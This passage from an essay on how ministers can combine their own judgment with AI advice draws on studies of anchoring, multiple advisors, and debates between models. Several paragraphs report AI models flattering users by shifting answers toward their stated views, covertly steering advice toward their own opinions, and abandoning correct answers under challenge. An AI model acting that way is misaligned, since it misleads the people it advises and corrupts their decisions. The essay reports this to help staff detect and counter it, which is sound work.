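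A minister may not accept a procedure in which a computer and a junior colleague can outvote her. Her staff could apply the procedure without her and report the result, but it would then be advice, which she might discount as people discount other advice. The tie-breaker's accuracy also matters. In *Beyond AI advice*, a highly accurate tie-breaker raised the gain over ordinary AI advice to between 6 and 17 points, depending on the first person's skill, while a poor one turned it into a small loss. A cabinet that never learns who was right can't easily tell which colleagues would be accurate tie-breakers.

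Numerical estimates can be combined by formula. SAGE, the forecasting system in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Sethi and colleagues, 2024), weights human and machine forecasts partly by assessed skill, which requires a record of scored forecasts. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) weights them by confidence, which would favour a model that always reports high confidence. A plain average requires neither past scores nor confidence ratings, and a cabinet could agree to use it before anyone has seen the estimates.

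### Recording an estimate before seeing the advice

A less drastic procedure has the leader write down her own estimate before she sees the AI's. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared estimating before and after seeing advice in five studies. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 1,232 people guessed strangers' ages from photographs. Some of the advice was absurd, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw the advice before the photograph shifted their guesses toward the bad advice and away from the good. Those who guessed first were more accurate, though advice in either order was better than none. People benefited without verifying the advice, but they could judge the photograph for themselves.

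The argument against having people form an opinion before they see advice is that they cling to it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods with the help of other people's estimates. Half of the students knew the food and gave their own estimate first. The others saw only a letter in place of the food's name, so they could not form an opinion. Their average error was 66 calories, compared with 76 for the first group, who kept their original answer 53 percent of the time.

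Writing the estimate down does not seem to have caused the problem. In a second study, students who knew the food saw the advice without recording an estimate first, and their average error was again 76. A minister who will form an opinion anyway therefore probably loses little by recording it. In a third study, students estimated from the advice alone, then learned the name of the food and could revise. Their final error was 66, compared with 78 for students who knew the food throughout.

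These results appear to conflict with Rader and colleagues' but may apply to different situations. The calorie students combined five or six independent estimates, and people weight such estimates more evenly when they have no opinion of their own. The people guessing ages had to decide how far to trust a single piece of advice, as a minister with one AI model does. A minister with one advisor should probably record her own view first. If she has several independent advisors, her staff could average their figures before she hears any of them. In the first calorie study, a plain average of the estimates had an error of 55, lower than that of either group of students.

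The students who did better were also less confident, at 47 percent compared with 56. A leader might therefore abandon the more accurate procedure because it leaves her less confident. *When guessing what another person would say is better than giving* (2012) tested a remedy that doesn't require hiding the question. After giving an initial opinion and seeing advice, some participants estimated what another judge would conclude from that advice, rather than giving their own best estimate. The researchers judged this an effective and practical way to correct the bias. A minister could ask herself what figure her counterpart in an allied government would settle on after seeing the same advice.

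People who record their own estimate before seeing advice can still be poor at rejecting wrong advice. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) assessed tissue samples on their own before they saw an AI system's figures. In their final estimates, they still gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. They moved toward it whether that improved or worsened their answers, and this effect was stronger under time pressure. If a minister in a crisis wrote down her estimate before seeing an AI forecast, her staff could see how far she had moved, but she might still move toward a bad forecast.

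Leaders may make less use of advice if they first choose a course of action than if they first record a numerical estimate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment in which people who had first chosen one of three options made less use of what other group members told them. A minister could therefore record how likely she thinks a blockade and talks are each to succeed, without yet recording which she prefers.

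She should also be free to write "I don't know". People become far less willing to say this once AI advice is available, and higher stakes did not reduce the effect in one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. A note made before anyone consulted the AI would at least remind the cabinet that it was uncertain at first.

### Keeping the leader's view from the AI

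Recording an estimate before seeking advice keeps the advice independent only if the advisor never sees the estimate. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) studied people who reveal their own estimate when they ask for advice. The journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP (December 18th, 2024)*, gives the example of asking how long a project will take and adding, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" In five studies with 6,981 people, including an estimate made the asker look more capable but made the final decision less accurate. The advisor's answer shared some of the asker's error, so averaging the two helped less.

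Unfortunately, thinking first makes people more likely to make the mistake of revealing their view to an advisor. In two further studies with 2,109 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (*What's Accessible Is Expressible*, 2025) found that this was more common among those who had engaged more deeply with the decision. A minister who works out that a blockade has a 40 percent chance of success may then ask the model whether 40 percent sounds right. An aide who doesn't know the minister's estimate should ask the model instead.

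The aide has to avoid mentioning possible answers as well as expressing opinions. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of a user's stance from the effect of the answer the user mentioned, and found that for short factual questions, the mention accounted for almost all of the influence on the model. If the same is true of forecasts, "I doubt it's as high as 40 percent" could still pull the model toward 40.

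Staff can measure how much a leader's stated view changes a model's answer, even if they don't know the right answer. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user's stated belief, so agreement doesn't count if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Staff could ask about the blockade in three fresh sessions, once neutrally, once adding that the minister favours a blockade, and once adding that she favours talks. If the model gives a 55 percent chance of success, then 70, then 40, her opinion shifts the estimate by 15 points in either direction, and the neutral answer is the one to use.

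Telling the model to ignore the user's opinion might also help, but it could make the model disagree with users who are right. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) therefore tests such instructions on both correct and incorrect user beliefs, and a ministry should do the same.

A model may give slanted advice even when the question is neutral. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) studied decisions with no right answer by forcing a model to pick a side and measuring how far its advice moved with the user's opinion and how far with its own. Its full title states that language models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions. Hiding the minister's view prevents the model from copying it, but if the model favours restraint, its advice may still favour talks. These AI studies measured models' answers, not people's decisions, so the evidence that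 withholding a view improves outcomes comes from studies of human advisors.

### Consulting several models

*More Isn't Always Better* tested whether more AI advisors improve decisions. In its first study, 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or whether someone would want a second date, with advice from one, three or five AI systems that were each right 70 percent of the time. People were more accurate with three advisors than with one when predicting incomes (74 percent versus 71) and second dates (68 percent versus 64), but not reoffending. Five advisors were no better than one on any task.

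Unanimous panels were persuasive whether right or wrong. When all three systems wrongly contradicted a correct answer about someone's income, people kept their answer 21 percent of the time. They kept it 60 percent of the time when one of the systems agreed with them. But split panels also made people less likely to adopt a correct answer. They adopted it 46 percent of the time when two systems gave it and 90 percent of the time when all three did. Consensus raised people's confidence and disagreement lowered it.

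A single dissenter among five advisors had a similar effect. In the reoffending task, the share of disagreements in which people switched to the majority's answer fell from 67 to 38 percent, but the share of correct majority answers they adopted also fell, from 68 to 35 percent. Dissent mainly made people take less advice, without reliably helping them choose when to take it. The advisors were simple statistical models trained on the same 500 cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so their disagreements may differ from those between leading language models.

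In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) explain mathematically why splits are hard to interpret. Condorcet's theorem says that if advisors are each right more than half of the time and err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. But a leader who consults more advisors also sees more disagreement. With 20 models that are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two models will dissent in about 61 percent of cases. If each model is right less than 80 percent of the time, two or more dissenters become more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. For models that are right 60 percent of the time, a panel of six is large enough.

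A minister shouldn't dismiss a panel just because it is divided, but a narrow majority is less reliable than a wide one. If 14 independent models are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 94 percent of the time on average, but only about 85 percent of the time when the vote is eight to six.

Unanimous advice can mislead a minister more than split advice. Three independent models that are each right 60 percent of the time will all agree on 28 percent of questions, and their shared answer will be right 77 percent of the time. If on half of all questions they instead repeat the same newspaper analysis, which is also right 60 percent of the time, they will agree more often, on 64 percent of questions, but their shared answer will be right only 64 percent of the time.

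The models' votes can't show whether the models are better than chance. On yes-or-no questions, three independent models that are each right 40 percent of the time will be unanimous as often as three that are each right 60 percent of the time, but their majority will usually be wrong. Adding more such models makes the majority wrong more often. Staff therefore need other evidence that the models are accurate before they treat a vote as an answer. Sasahara and colleagues limit their framework to questions that have a correct answer, and advise keeping a minority's warning of a serious risk visible even when the system presents a single combined answer. That advice suits a cabinet, since one model's warning that the adversary might use nuclear weapons deserves attention even if nine others disagree.

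### The case against, and debates between models

Asking a model for the best case against its own recommendation takes little effort and could expose something a minister had missed. The closest evidence in *Beyond AI advice* comes from reviews of beer and books, where one type of explanation highlighted the words that favoured each of the two possible answers. Across all the types of explanation it examined, the paper found no clear improvement in people's ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. That is discouraging because these people could read the review and check the highlighted words, and a minister cannot check strategic advice this way.

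If a model can write a persuasive case against any plan, the fact that it has written one against a particular plan is not evidence about that plan, though the contents of the case may still be useful. For example, if the case mentions that the port has a second railway line, staff can check a map and the minister can revise her estimate of how long the port will hold out. A claim that the adversary's president fears humiliation more than hunger gives her another possibility to consider, but she has no way to tell how likely it is. Opposing arguments should therefore help most when someone can verify them.

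Staff should also avoid treating a model's change of answer as evidence that its first answer was wrong. *Not One Belief* describes earlier experiments in which asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy, and others in which ChatGPT failed to defend correct answers against invalid arguments. If an aide challenges the blockade recommendation and the model switches to talks, the aide has learned little about the merits of a blockade. Asking for the case against each option in a separate session would avoid this pressure.

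In a structured debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. *More Isn't Always Better* suggests having AI advisors debate first, then present a consensus or a summary of the arguments. Its experiments did not test this, and it warns that filtering out disagreement could increase overreliance.

Models that see each other's answers also stop being independent. Sasahara and colleagues describe experiments in which models abandoned correct answers they had reached alone after seeing a simulated consensus of other models for a wrong one. A peer arguing for the correct answer reduced these errors, which is the best argument for assigning one model to dissent. But the researchers knew the correct answer and could have the dissenter defend it. A ministry wouldn't know, so its dissenter might talk the other models out of a good answer. Staff should at least save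 each model's first answer, since agreement after a debate is much weaker evidence than agreement before it.

A debate, like a one-sided case, is hard to judge when the claims can't be checked. If one model claims that a treaty lets neutral ships through, its opponent can cite the clause and staff can read it. But neither model can produce evidence to settle a disagreement about what the president secretly wants, so the minister may end up choosing whichever argument is better written.

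### Talking to colleagues after consulting the AI

The executives who discussed Nvidia's share price did better than those who consulted ChatGPT, but none of them did both. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) is closer to the case of a cabinet discussing a model's answer, because it examined how second opinions from other people change how decision-makers rely on an AI model. According to Sasahara and colleagues, its findings imply that second opinions improve reliance only if they don't contradict the AI too often when it is right. When the right answer is unknown, a minister can't tell whether her colleagues meet that condition. If they object to everything the model recommends, they will talk her out of its good advice as well as its bad advice.

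Berger and colleagues cite research showing that when people decide in sequence, early opinions can sway later ones and lock a group into the wrong choice. If the minister opens a meeting by reading out the model's forecast and six colleagues then agree with it, their agreement may add little evidence. She could instead have each of them write down a probability before they see the forecast or hear her view. If most of them wrote something close to the model's 70 percent, their agreement would be stronger evidence, provided they hadn't all asked the same model beforehand.
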